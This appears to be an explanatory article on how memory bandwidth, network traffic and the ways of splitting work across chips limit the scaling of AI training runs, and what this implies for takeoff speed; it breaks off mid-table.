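# Communication and parallelism limits on AI scaling, and what they mean for the speed of takeoff

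## How a training run is spread over many chips

Communication and parallelism limits on AI scaling arise when many computer chips work together on one AI model. Training a large model on a single chip would take centuries, so developers divide the arithmetic among tens of thousands of chips or more. The chips must also read numbers from memory, send partial results to one another and wait for the slowest to finish. Extra chips shorten the arithmetic but leave many of these delays unchanged and lengthen others, so beyond some cluster size, adding more is no longer worthwhile.

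These limits matter for forecasts of *takeoff*, the period in which AI systems go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Forecasters disagree about whether it would last months or decades. The case for a fast takeoff usually rests on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research faster. In a *software intelligence explosion*, this loop accelerates progress through better training methods and model designs, without any added hardware.

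With or without new hardware, the research needs experiments and the new models need training, and both require many chips working together. The overhead of splitting up the work could slow the loop. A slowdown of a few percent would hardly matter to a forecast, but a tenfold slowdown would stretch a one-year takeoff to ten years.

### What a training run computes

A language model processes text as *tokens*, fragments that are often a short word or part of a longer one. The model itself is a very long list of numbers, called *parameters* or weights, arranged in layers. In the *forward pass*, the tokens, converted to numbers, go through the layers in order. Each layer multiplies them by its weights, and the last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The *backward pass* goes through the layers in reverse and calculates the *gradient*, which describes how a small change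 in each weight would change the prediction error. The *weight update* then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

Developers update the weights once per *batch* of tokens. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one of its models with one update every 19.9 seconds and 273 billion tokens a day, or about 63 million tokens per batch. All the tokens in a batch are processed with the same weights, so different chips can process different parts of the batch at the same time. But updates must happen one after another, because each starts from the weights that the last one produced. Adding chips doesn't change this, so the speedup from more chips depends heavily on how large a batch can usefully be.

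The total arithmetic follows from two numbers. For each token, the forward pass uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP (floating-point operations). The backward pass costs about twice as much, since it computes gradients both for the weights and for the values that flow between layers. That makes six:

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

Here $C$ is the size of the run in FLOP, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about $6 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 3.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. An H100, the chip that NVIDIA released in 2022, performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so a single H100 at full speed would need more than 1,100 years. The rule is approximate and leaves out some of the work of comparing tokens with one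 another, which grows with the length of the text. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, $N$ counts only the parameters in use.

### From chip to site

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs). NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, now in full production, packs 72 of them into one rack. Each GPU performs $4 \times 10^{15}$ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and over four times as many on 8-bit numbers. It has 288 gigabytes of main memory in the same package as its arithmetic units. Inside the rack, NVIDIA's NVLink connections let any GPU write directly into the memory of any other. Hot Chips' *AI Rack Tutorial* (2025) calls such a group a scale-up domain, and calls the slower InfiniBand or Ethernet network that joins these groups the scale-out network. A 100-megawatt facility holds about 40,000 Rubin GPUs in some 550 racks. The largest sites draw several times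 that power and spread over more than one building.

| Level | Connection | Bandwidth per GPU | Delay for a very small transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a chip | Main memory | 19.2 TB/s | about 0.4 µs |
| Within a rack | NVLink | 3 TB/s | about 0.8 µs |
| Between racks in a building | InfiniBand or Ethernet | 0.45 TB/s, both directions together | 2.8–5.6 µs |
| Between buildings on a site | Optical fibre | depends on how much fibre the owner lays | a further 5 µs per kilometre |

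The bandwidths are NVIDIA's figures for Vera Rubin, while the delays come from older machines. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (2025) gives about 659 clock cycles for a read from an H100's main memory. *Every μs Matters* (Shen, Korzh and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.79 microseconds for a write from one GPU to another on NVIDIA's GB200, from the generation before Rubin. The figures for links between racks come from DeepSeek, which found InfiniBand through a single switch fastest and Ethernet across several switches slowest. The fibre delay follows from the speed of light in glass.

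Going from the rack to the building adds less delay than it appears to. DeepSeek timed its messages from processor to processor, including the software in between, and measured 3.3 microseconds even over NVLink. Much of the delay therefore occurs at the two ends of a connection, where better software can reduce it. Shen and colleagues did this for the *all-reduce*, an exchange in which every chip contributes a partial result and receives the total. With four GPUs and a small message, their method took 2.37 microseconds, compared with 11 for NVIDIA's older method. The minimum the hardware allows is about 1.4.

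Bandwidth is a harder problem, because it falls more than sixfold at each step outward, from memory to NVLink and from NVLink to the network. It also improves more slowly than arithmetic, even though faster chips need their data sooner. The preceding rack, the GB300 NVL72, had about 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 1.8 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth per GPU, according to StorageReview. Rubin multiplies those by about 2.4 and 1.7, but it speeds up 4-bit training arithmetic by a factor of 3.5.

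### Dividing the work

Developers have four main ways to split a training run:

- *Data parallelism* gives each group of chips a full copy of the model and its own share of the batch, and the groups add up their gradients before each update.
- *Tensor parallelism* cuts the weight matrices inside each layer into pieces, so that several chips compute one layer together.
- *Pipeline parallelism* places successive layers on different chips, which pass their results down the line.
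- *Expert parallelism* works for "mixture-of-experts" models, whose layers contain many specialized sub-networks: the experts sit on different chips, and each token travels only to the few that a routing step picks for it.

In DeepSeek-V3 the routing step picks 8 experts out of 256, and one further expert handles every token.

Large runs combine these methods, and the number of chips is the product of the splits. *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, by the research institute Epoch AI, gives the example of Falcon-180B, whose developers used 64-way data, 8-way pipeline and 8-way tensor parallelism on 4,096 GPUs ($64 \times 8 \times 8$). Each method causes more traffic the further a developer pushes it, so several moderate splits cause less than one extreme split. Tensor parallelism needs the most frequent exchanges, so developers usually keep it within groups of GPUs connected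 by NVLink.

The standard measure of how well all this works is *utilization*, in full model FLOP utilization or MFU:

$$\text{MFU} = \frac{6 \times N \times \text{tokens per second}}{\text{number of chips} \times \text{peak FLOP per second of one chip}}$$

The top line is the arithmetic that the model needs, and the bottom line is what the chips could do if they never paused. DeepSeek got 432 trillion useful operations a second from each of 2,048 GPUs, against a peak of about 988 trillion, for an MFU of 43.7%. Each update took 19.9 seconds, and chips sat idle in the pipeline for about 2 of those seconds. *RAPID-LLM* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta reached about 38% with Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s. At an MFU of 38%, the 400-billion-parameter example above would take 68 days. Llama 3.1 405B, which is nearly the same size, took around two months.

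Differences of a few percentage points between published utilization figures mean little, because developers calculate them differently. DeepSeek's 43.7% falls to 38.9% under a stricter count of the comparisons between tokens. Both figures are percentages of the chips' peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, although DeepSeek did much of the multiplication in 8-bit arithmetic, for which the peak is about twice as high.

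### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that the part of a job that nobody can divide limits the gain from dividing the rest. If a share $s$ of the work is serial, meaning that it has to happen one step after another, then $n$ chips speed up the job by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{s + (1 - s)/n}$$

Suppose a job takes 100 hours on one chip, and one of those hours is serial work that can't be split across chips. With 100 chips, the other 99 hours shrink to 0.99 hours, so the job takes about two hours, a speedup of 50. With 1,000 chips the speedup is 91. With 10,000 it is 99, and over 99% of the hardware's capacity is wasted. The speedup can't exceed 100, because the serial hour always remains.

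Real training runs do far better than this because training is unusually easy to divide. Meta's 16,384 chips reached 38% of their combined peak, which means that the serial share was no more than about 0.01%.

Amdahl's formula also assumes a job of fixed size, but developers mostly use extra chips to train larger models on larger batches. The divisible part of the work then grows with the cluster, so the serial share shrinks. This works as long as larger batches keep helping the model learn. In another respect, the formula overestimates the speedup, because it treats delays as constant, whereas communication between chips tends to take longer as their number rises.

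### How fast training runs and data centers have grown

The computation used in the largest language-model training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to the November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Epoch AI estimates an uncertainty range of fourfold to sixfold. It lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest run whose size is known, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. If growth has stayed on trend since then, the largest runs of late 2026 would be near $5 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, about a quarter of the size at which Epoch AI estimated that utilization would start to fall.

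Data centers have kept up with the growth in training runs. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers a longer period, reports a doubling every nine months for leading AI supercomputers. Measured in H100-equivalents, each the capacity of one H100 chip, the record has risen from 100,000 in September 2024 to 1.5 million now, at SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. Meta expects to have 3.7 million at its Hyperion site by January 2028. Electrical power at the record site has doubled more slowly, every ten months according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, because newer chips do more work per watt. If all of Colossus 2 trained one model for three months at 40% utilization, it would perform nearly $5 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, which agrees with the trend in training runs.

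Having enough computing capacity does not guarantee that a site can use all its chips for a single training run. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta, the largest data center in December 2025, could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. Unlike those separate runs, which don't need to exchange data with one another, a single run 23 times as large has to keep every chip synchronized.

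The fivefold annual growth comes from longer runs, faster chips and more chips. Epoch AI found that the length of training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and according to its *What you need to know about AI chips*, the speed of a single chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. The remaining growth, about 2.2-fold a year, comes from using more chips per run. Runs cannot keep getting longer for much longer. On current trends the largest will reach about nine months around 2027, and beyond that length a developer does better to start later with newer hardware and methods. After that, sustaining fivefold growth would require the number of chips per run to grow about threefold a year.

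## Memory bandwidth inside each chip

During training, a chip keeps most of its numbers in main memory and has to move them to its arithmetic units before it can compute with them. An H100 performs about $2 \times 10^{15}$ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which take up one byte each, but its main memory delivers only $3.35 \times 10^{12}$ bytes a second. If the chip used each number only once after fetching it, its arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time.

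Chips can get around this by reusing each number many times before fetching the next, and they have small, fast memories close to their arithmetic units for this purpose. Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work of training, allows plenty of reuse because every row of one matrix is multiplied by every column of the other. Simpler steps allow almost none. Adding two lists of numbers, for example, takes one addition for every three bytes moved, so an H100 would do it at less than a thousandth of its peak speed. Developers can often merge such a step with a neighbouring matrix multiplication, which avoids the extra memory transfers. For that reason, *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) concentrates on matrix multiplication in its theoretical model of training on very large clusters.

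### When memory keeps up with arithmetic

*Arithmetic intensity* is the number of multiply-accumulates (MACs) a job performs for each byte it moves to or from main memory. A MAC is a multiplication followed by an addition, so it counts as 2 FLOP. A chip's peak arithmetic speed divided by its memory bandwidth gives the intensity at which a job can fully use both. For the H100, that is $10^{15}$ MAC per second divided by $3.35 \times 10^{12}$ bytes per second, or about 299 MAC per byte. A job with an intensity of 150 would leave the arithmetic units idle about half the time.

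The intensity of a matrix multiplication depends only on the sizes of the matrices. In a forward pass, for example, an $M \times K$ matrix of a layer's weights could multiply a $K \times N$ matrix holding $N$ tokens, each represented by $K$ numbers. The result has $M \times N$ entries, each a sum of $K$ products, so the multiplication takes $MKN$ MAC. If each number takes one byte and the chip fetches each number only once, it reads $MK + KN$ bytes and writes $MN$.

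Chips can load the next numbers while they multiply the current ones. Memory therefore causes no delay as long as moving the data takes no longer than the arithmetic:

$$\frac{MK + KN + MN}{B} \le \frac{MKN}{C}$$

Here $B$ is the memory bandwidth in bytes per second and $C$ the arithmetic speed in MAC per second. Multiplying both sides by $B$ and dividing by $MKN$ gives the balance condition:

$$\frac{1}{M} + \frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{K} \le \frac{B}{C}$$

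On an H100 the right-hand side is 1/299. If all three dimensions are equal, the condition becomes $3/M \le 1/299$, so the matrices must be at least about 896 by 896.

The smallest dimension matters most. Because $1/N$ alone must stay below 1/299, an H100 can't reach full speed when it processes fewer than 299 tokens at a time, however large the weight matrix is. Text generation often processes far fewer, so it reaches the memory limit much sooner than training does.

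Rubin needs larger matrices. NVIDIA lists $17.5 \times 10^{15}$ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or $8.75 \times 10^{15}$ MAC a second. With 19.2 TB/s of memory bandwidth, the balance point is about 456 MAC per byte, and square matrices must have sides of about 1,367. Switching to 4-bit numbers doesn't change the required matrix size, because the arithmetic speed doubles but each number takes up half the space.

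Both sizes are minimums for an ideal chip. Real chips sometimes fetch the same number twice, and the data must pass through several levels of on-chip memory, any of which can be too slow. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's full simulation uses the longest of the arithmetic time and the data-movement times at each level, then adds a fixed start-up delay. For small matrices, this delay can be longer than the rest of the calculation. The arithmetic for multiplying two 896-by-896 matrices would take an H100 about 0.7 microseconds, but they measured a minimum of about 4.5 microseconds for any multiplication on the older A100.

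### How splitting a job shrinks the matrices

Layers in large models are much wider than 1,367, so memory bandwidth would not limit a chip that had a whole layer and plenty of tokens to itself. Bandwidth starts to become a limit when more chips share the same layer and batch, because each chip then gets a smaller piece of the multiplication.

The Falcon-180B training run shows how far developers have been from the memory bandwidth limit in practice. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that each GPU multiplied a 12,288 × 6,144 piece of a weight matrix by the numbers for 2,048 tokens. The table starts from that piece and adds chips in two ways, with the model and batch unchanged. The last two columns give the highest utilization that memory bandwidth would allow, assuming one byte per number.

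| How each chip's piece changes | Chips | Piece per chip | MAC per byte | H100 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original split | 4,096 | 12,288 × 6,144 × 2,048 | 1,365 | 100% | 100% |
| One-eighth of the tokens | 32,768 | 12,288 × 6,144 × 256 | 241 | 81% | 53% |
| Half of each dimension | 32,768 | 6,144 × 3,072 × 1,024 | 683 | 100% | 100% |
| 1/64 of the tokens | 262,144 | 12,288 × 6,144 × 32 | 32 | 11% | 7% |
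| A quarter of each dimension | 262,144 | 3,072 × 1,536 × 512 | 341 | 100% | 75% |

With 64 times as many chips, a developer who divides only the tokens loses about nine-tenths of the hardware's capacity. Dividing all three dimensions of the matrix multiplication avoids most of that loss. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show that, for a given number of chips, memory traffic is lowest when each chip's piece is a cube. If the pieces keep the same shape as developers add chips, arithmetic intensity (the operations performed per byte of memory traffic) falls only as the cube root of the number of chips, so using eight times as many chips halves it.

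Memory bandwidth thus causes a gradual decline in utilization, not a hard stop. Even after memory has become the bottleneck, eight times as many chips, each at half the utilization, still do four times as much work per second, though each operation costs twice as much.

Cutting the work evenly, however, requires more tensor parallelism and therefore more network traffic. Data and pipeline parallelism avoid much of that traffic but divide the tokens. A pipeline works only if developers feed the batch through it in many small groups, and each chip has to read its weights again for every group.

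Mixture-of-experts models make the groups smaller, because each expert processes only some of the tokens. DeepSeek-V3 routes each token to 8 of 256 experts, so a group of 2,048 tokens gives the average expert 64. Raising that average to 1,367 would take a group of almost 44,000 tokens. Expert parallelism helps by gathering the tokens routed to an expert from many chips onto the chip that holds it.

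Developers can also enlarge the matrices by making the layers wider or the batch bigger. But beyond a certain size, a bigger batch adds little to what the model learns, and nobody knows how far developers can trade depth for width before the model learns less well.

### Keeping the weights in on-chip memory

The size of these token groups matters because the weights and their gradients normally sit in main memory. During the backward pass, a chip adds each group's contribution to a running total of the gradient. For every weight, it moves 2 bytes to read the old total and write the new one, and it performs one MAC per token in the group. An H100 therefore needs groups of about 600 tokens, twice its balance point of 299, and Rubin needs about 910.

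This requirement disappears if a developer spreads each copy of the model over enough chips that each chip's share fits in its on-chip memory, where the weights and gradients can stay for the whole batch. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put the minimum group then at 16 tokens, because the matrix units typically take at least 8 at a time and another 8 should be loading meanwhile. This group is 37 times smaller than the H100's usual minimum, which would let a developer divide the same batch among many more chips.

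The difficulty is that the chips sharing one copy of the model need enough on-chip memory for both the weights and the gradients, or twice the size of the model. NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPU, a chip for generating text, has 500 megabytes of on-chip memory with a bandwidth of 150 TB/s, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years*, and performs $1.2 \times 10^{15}$ operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Its balance point is only 4 MAC per byte, so 12-by-12 matrices would be large enough to keep bandwidth from limiting it. But the weights and gradients of a 400-billion-parameter model, at one byte each, would fill the on-chip memory of 1,600 of these chips, while they would fit in the main memory of three Rubin GPUs.

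Spreading a model this thinly also requires the chips to exchange partial results much more often, which replaces the memory problem with a network problem. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's calculations, H100s could keep their weights on-chip at full speed in NVIDIA's SuperPOD configuration, whose faster links between machines allowed about 20 times as much tensor parallelism. Delays then replaced bandwidth as the limit.

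### How the balance has shifted since 2022

Whether arithmetic has outgrown memory depends on the size of the numbers, as a comparison of the H100 with Rubin shows:

| | H100 (2022) | Rubin (2026) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic, FLOP/s | $1 \times 10^{15}$ | $4 \times 10^{15}$ | 4.0× |
| 8-bit arithmetic, FLOP/s | $2 \times 10^{15}$ | $17.5 \times 10^{15}$ | 8.8× |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | 5.7× |
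| Minimum side of square matrices, 16-bit | 896 | 625 | |
| Minimum side of square matrices, 8-bit | 896 | 1,367 | |

Memory bandwidth has improved faster than 16-bit arithmetic, so 16-bit training can now reach a chip's full speed with smaller matrices. But 8-bit arithmetic has improved faster than memory bandwidth, so 8-bit training needs larger ones. NVIDIA has put most of its gains into low-precision arithmetic, so developers who want Rubin's full speed face the tighter memory limit.

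Even at 8 bits, the minimum side has grown slowly, by 11% a year over four years, as arithmetic grew about 1.7-fold a year and bandwidth about 1.5-fold. That trend is based on only two chips, but the growth in chips per run seems to be the bigger problem. With a fixed model and batch, using 2.2 times as many chips each year would shrink the sides of an evenly cut piece by a factor of 1.3 a year. Larger models and batches offset part of that.

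Chip designers' requirements also affect bandwidth, which depends on how many memory stacks fit around the processor and how fast their pins can signal. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, NVIDIA originally advertised 13 TB/s for Rubin, then asked memory makers for pins much faster than the industry standard to catch up with a rival AMD chip. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* reported 22 TB/s at Rubin's launch in January 2026. The memory makers struggled to reach that speed, and in October *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (Amir, 2026) reported that NVIDIA had lowered its specification. The minimum side would have been about 1,190 at 22 TB/s, so the cut raised it by 15%.

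### The memory shortage of 2026

Rubin's main memory is *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), which consists of stacks of DRAM chips. Demand for HBM far exceeds supply. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make more than 90% of the world's DRAM, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*. A new factory costs $15–20 billion and usually takes several years to start production.

SK Hynix, which supplies NVIDIA, warned in October that the memory shortage could last through 2030. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that long-term agreements already cover more than half of the company's production capacity for 2027 and 2028. Its customers want over twice as much HBM as it can ship, according to *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026). SK Hynix has an interest in predicting scarcity, but the contracts are firmer evidence because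 buyers don't usually commit years ahead to something they expect to become plentiful.

The shortage could still end early. SK Hynix plans to spend at least 40 trillion won (about $30 billion) on capacity this year, a third more than in 2025. Its share price has fallen about half since the middle of the year, partly because investors fear a slowdown in AI spending. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) raises the possibility that the industry will end up with too much capacity.

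A shortage of memory chips differs from a limit on parallelism. Suppose a developer has 100,000 GPUs and wants 200,000. In a shortage, it can't buy the second 100,000, so a training run takes twice as long as it would have, but each GPU works as efficiently as before. Under a parallelism limit, the developer can buy them, but doubling the cluster doesn't double its speed. More factories would fix the shortage, while easing the parallelism limit requires faster memory, wider layers or larger batches. A shortage also holds back everything the developer does, including small, separate experiments, whereas a parallelism limit affects only large single jobs.

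In its 2024 study of how far training could grow by 2030, Epoch AI counted HBM production among the limits on the number of chips and treated delays within a training run separately. It estimated that manufacturers could supply the equivalent of about 100 million H100s for a single run by 2030, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. Electrical power would probably run short first, followed by chips. That estimate predates the current shortage.

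Scarce memory can still make parallelism harder by changing the chips themselves. Nexithon Technologies interprets NVIDIA's cut in Rubin's bandwidth as a way to qualify more of the available memory for use. NVIDIA is also reportedly testing versions of its next chip, Rubin Ultra, with as little as 192 gigabytes of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra*. That is two-thirds of what Rubin has, so developers would have to spread each copy of a model over more chips.

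The memory shortage would slow a takeoff that depends on building more data centers. It would not directly hold back a software intelligence explosion, but the memory bandwidth of existing chips would still limit how finely developers, human or AI, could split a training run.

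## The network traffic that each kind of parallelism creates

How developers split a training run across chips affects how much data the chips exchange, how often they exchange it, and whether they can keep computing in the meantime. Data and tensor parallelism rely on the all-reduce, in which chips add up partial results. In pipeline and expert parallelism, chips instead send each other the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model.

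The traffic is easier to compare using a single example, a model of 96 identical blocks, each with two weight matrices of 12,288 by 49,152, for 116 billion parameters in total. It is trained on 4,096 Rubin GPUs with 4.2 million tokens per update. As in the Falcon-180B run, the GPUs hold 64 copies of the model, each split into 8 pipeline stages with 8-way tensor parallelism.

### The all-reduce

Suppose four chips each hold a list of four million numbers, and all four chips need the sum of the lists. If every chip sent its whole list to the other three, each would receive 12 million numbers. Chips can halve that by working in two stages:

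1. *Reduce-scatter.* Each chip takes charge of one quarter of the list. It receives the other three chips' numbers for that quarter, three million in all, and adds them to its own.
2. *All-gather.* Each chip sends its finished quarter to the other three, so each receives another three million numbers.

Every chip has then received six million numbers, or 1.5 for each number on the list. With $n$ chips, this ratio is $2(n-1)/n$, which is 1.97 for 64 chips and always below 2.

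Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show that chips can't do better if each message carries one partial sum. The total for any position on the list needs a contribution from every chip, so at least $n-1$ messages must arrive before any chip can have it. The other $n-1$ chips then need at least one more message each, which makes at least $2(n-1)$ messages, shared among $n$ chips.

### Data parallelism

With data parallelism, the copies of the model combine their gradients in one all-reduce per update. The traffic this creates depends on the number of parameters, not the number of tokens, so a larger batch gives the chips more arithmetic for the same traffic.

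Chips can do part of this exchange while they compute. The backward pass finishes the gradients of the last layers first, so the chips can start sending those while they work on earlier layers. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) mentions this possibility, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that none of the gradient exchange overlaps with arithmetic, which makes their theory somewhat pessimistic here.

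Updating the weights between the two stages of the all-reduce also saves memory. After the reduce-scatter, each chip can update only its own portion of the weights, so it needs to store the optimizer's running statistics only for that portion. The all-gather then distributes the new weights instead of the gradients. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) puts the statistics for all of Llama 3.1 405B at 4,860 GB, six times the size of the weights.

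### Tensor parallelism

Tensor parallelism gives each chip a slice of both weight matrices in a block. A chip can multiply by its slice of the first matrix without communicating with the others. After multiplying by its slice of the second, it has only a partial sum for each token, so the chips need an all-reduce before the next block can start. The backward pass requires another all-reduce. This traffic grows with the number of tokens and blocks, and it occurs throughout the update.

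The example leaves out attention, the part of a model that compares tokens with one another. Attention needs its own pair of all-reduces, which brings the total to four per layer. Li and colleagues count six when chips save memory by repeating the forward pass during the backward pass.

In tests on models of 39 to 145 billion parameters, tensor parallelism caused more than 99% of the traffic. But the tests used at most two copies of the model, so the result may not hold for clusters with hundreds of copies. As developers divide the same batch among more copies, each copy handles fewer tokens and has less tensor-parallel traffic, while its gradients stay the same size.

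Tensor-parallel traffic is also hard to overlap with computation, because the next multiplication needs the result. Li and colleagues report that chips usually have to wait for it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph optimistically assume complete overlap, which would require chips to work on other tokens in the meantime.

With more than about eight chips, developers can reduce the traffic by cutting the matrices in both directions, into roughly square pieces. Total traffic then grows only with the square root of the number of chips. But each block needs twice as many all-reduces, which matters when delay rather than bandwidth is the limit.

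The design of the model can affect network traffic as much as the number of chips does. *BOOST* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied models that save arithmetic by replacing each large weight matrix with two thin ones. Standard tensor parallelism would multiply the traffic per block by 5 to 6.5, because it adds an all-reduce for every pair of thin matrices. Moving the all-reduces to the narrow point between the two matrices brought traffic slightly below that of the original model, and training ran 1.46 to 1.91 times as fast.

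### Pipeline parallelism

A pipeline needs little bandwidth. For each token, a stage sends 12,288 numbers to the next stage in the forward pass and receives the same number back in the backward pass. Its main drawback is idle time. If the whole batch went through eight stages together, only one stage would be working at any moment.

Developers therefore cut each copy's share of the batch into *microbatches*, which follow one another through the pipeline. The last stage still has to wait while the first microbatch passes through all the earlier ones, and the same happens in reverse during the backward pass. This idle time is the *pipeline bubble*. With $n_{\text{pipe}}$ stages and $m$ microbatches, the last stage waits $n_{\text{pipe}}-1$ steps and then works for $m$ steps, so its idle share is

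$$\frac{n_{\text{pipe}}-1}{n_{\text{pipe}}-1+m}$$

In the example, 32 microbatches of 2,048 tokens would leave each chip idle 7/39 of the time, or 18%. Using more, smaller microbatches would reduce the idle time but increase memory traffic.

*Interleaving* reduces the bubble without making the microbatches smaller. The first stage could hold blocks 1–3, 25–27, 49–51 and 73–75 instead of 12 consecutive blocks, and the other stages would follow the same pattern. Each microbatch then goes through the pipeline four times. The pipeline fills four times as fast, because each stage handles only three blocks before passing the microbatch on. In the formula, $m$ becomes $i \times m$, where $i$ is the number of trips, and the bubble falls to 7/135, or 5%. Pipeline traffic rises about fourfold, but from a very low level.

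*Zero-bubble* schedules can remove the idle time entirely. During the backward pass, an earlier stage needs only the gradients for the values that flow between layers. A chip can send those first and calculate the gradients for its own weights later, when it would otherwise be idle. The schedule that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use in their theory needs at least $2n_{\text{pipe}}-1$ microbatches, or 15 in the example, and about twice as much memory as interleaving. They consider the extra memory negligible in large clusters.

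### Expert parallelism

An expert layer requires two exchanges between chips in the forward pass. In the *dispatch*, chips send each token to the chips that hold its chosen experts. In the *combine*, those chips return their results. Any chip may have tokens for any other, so engineers call each exchange an *all-to-all*. The backward pass repeats both, which makes four exchanges per layer.

In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's much simpler theory, each token goes to a single expert and then directly to an expert in the next block, so each block needs one transfer per token in the forward pass and one in the backward pass. The same transfer can also move the token to the next pipeline stage, with almost no extra traffic. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to eight experts and brings eight results back, in both passes. If the eight experts are on different chips, that is 32 transfers per token per block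 instead of 2, so the theory's formula would underestimate the traffic by a factor of 16. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph acknowledge that models with several experts per token behave more like tensor parallelism, but they don't model them separately.

The theory also assumes that every expert receives the same number of tokens. In practice some experts receive more, and the chips that hold the others have to wait. Li and colleagues found that traffic became more even over the first 500 updates of a small expert model, since training rewards a balanced load. But the total traffic rose, because more and more tokens went to two experts instead of one.

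Expert models also do less arithmetic during which the chips can send data. Adding experts increases the memory required, and so the number of chips, but leaves the arithmetic per token almost unchanged, whereas adding parameters to an ordinary model increases it. DeepSeek-V3 has 685 billion parameters, counting a module that predicts additional tokens, but uses only 37 billion for each token. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* concludes that communication limits the training of such models unless developers design the parallelism around it. One remedy is to use tensor parallelism for a block's attention and expert parallelism for its experts, whose matrices are often too small to split further.

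### Adding up the traffic

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas give the quantity of numbers that all chips together receive per update:

| Method | Numbers received per update | Example, per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Data | $2N(n_{\text{data}}-1)$ | 7.1 GB |
| Tensor, one direction | $4bLd(n_{\text{tensor}}-1)$ | 68 GB |
| Tensor, both directions, many chips | about $8bL\sqrt{d \, d_{\text{ff}} \, n_{\text{tensor}}}$ | not used |
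| Pipeline | $2bd(i \, n_{\text{pipe}}-1)$ | 0.35 GB |
| Expert | $2bd(L-1)(n_{\text{expert}}-1)/n_{\text{expert}}$ | none |

$N$ is the number of parameters, $b$ the number of tokens in the batch, $L$ the number of blocks, and $d$ and $d_{\text{ff}}$ the two dimensions of the weight matrices (12,288 and 49,152). Each $n$ is the number of parts a method splits the work into, and $i$ is the number of trips through the pipeline, which is 1 here. The last column is the total divided by 4,096 chips, assuming two bytes per number.

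At full speed in 16-bit arithmetic, a Rubin GPU would need 178 milliseconds for its share of the update. NVLink delivers 1.5 TB/s in each direction, so the tensor traffic takes 45 milliseconds. Over the slower network between racks, at about 0.225 TB/s, it would take 300 milliseconds, longer than the arithmetic. The gradients and pipeline traffic are small enough for the slower network, where they take 32 and 1.6 milliseconds respectively.

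Low-precision arithmetic worsens the balance between computation and communication. With 8-bit multiplication, the arithmetic would take only 41 milliseconds, which is less time than the tensor traffic would take unless the chips also exchanged their results in a smaller format.

If the example were a mixture-of-experts model of the same width and depth, with its experts spread over 64 chips, the expert formula would give 4.7 GB per chip for sending each token one way to one expert. Sending each token to eight experts and back would raise that to about 76 GB, more than the traffic from tensor parallelism.

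These figures assume that every link runs at its rated speed. In production data that Li and colleagues obtained from a partner company, communication took up to 20% of the time for one model and up to 55% for another, on clusters of 384 to 1,664 GPUs.

### Why developers combine the methods

No single method could run the example well. Compared with the mixed split, the chips would exchange about six times as much data with 4,096 copies and no other splits, and over 30 times as much with 4,096-way tensor parallelism. A pipeline could have at most 96 stages, one for each of the model's blocks.

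Combining methods creates less traffic than relying on one, because the number of chips is the product of the splits, while the total traffic is only the sum of each method's traffic. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate how to expand a large cluster with the least traffic when all links are equally fast. To use 16 times as many chips, a developer should use twice as many copies of the model, twice as many pipeline stages and four times as much tensor parallelism. Tensor traffic grows with the square root of the split, so each method's traffic doubles, as does the total. Adding only copies would multiply the gradient traffic by 16.

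If the model and batch stay the same, the network eventually takes longer than the arithmetic, however the developer divides the work. Even in this best case, each chip now does one-sixteenth of the arithmetic but receives one-eighth of the data, so it receives twice as much data per operation. Once every block has its own pipeline stage, the pipeline can't grow further, and the traffic per operation doubles with every eightfold increase in chips.

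The next table shows this for the example, using two ways to divide a cluster eight times larger. The last column gives the highest possible utilization if chips can compute during the tensor traffic but not during the gradient exchange. It leaves out pipeline bubbles and limits on memory bandwidth.

| Chips | Data × tensor × pipeline | Arithmetic | Tensor traffic over NVLink | Gradients over the network | Highest utilization |
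|---|---|---|---|---|---|
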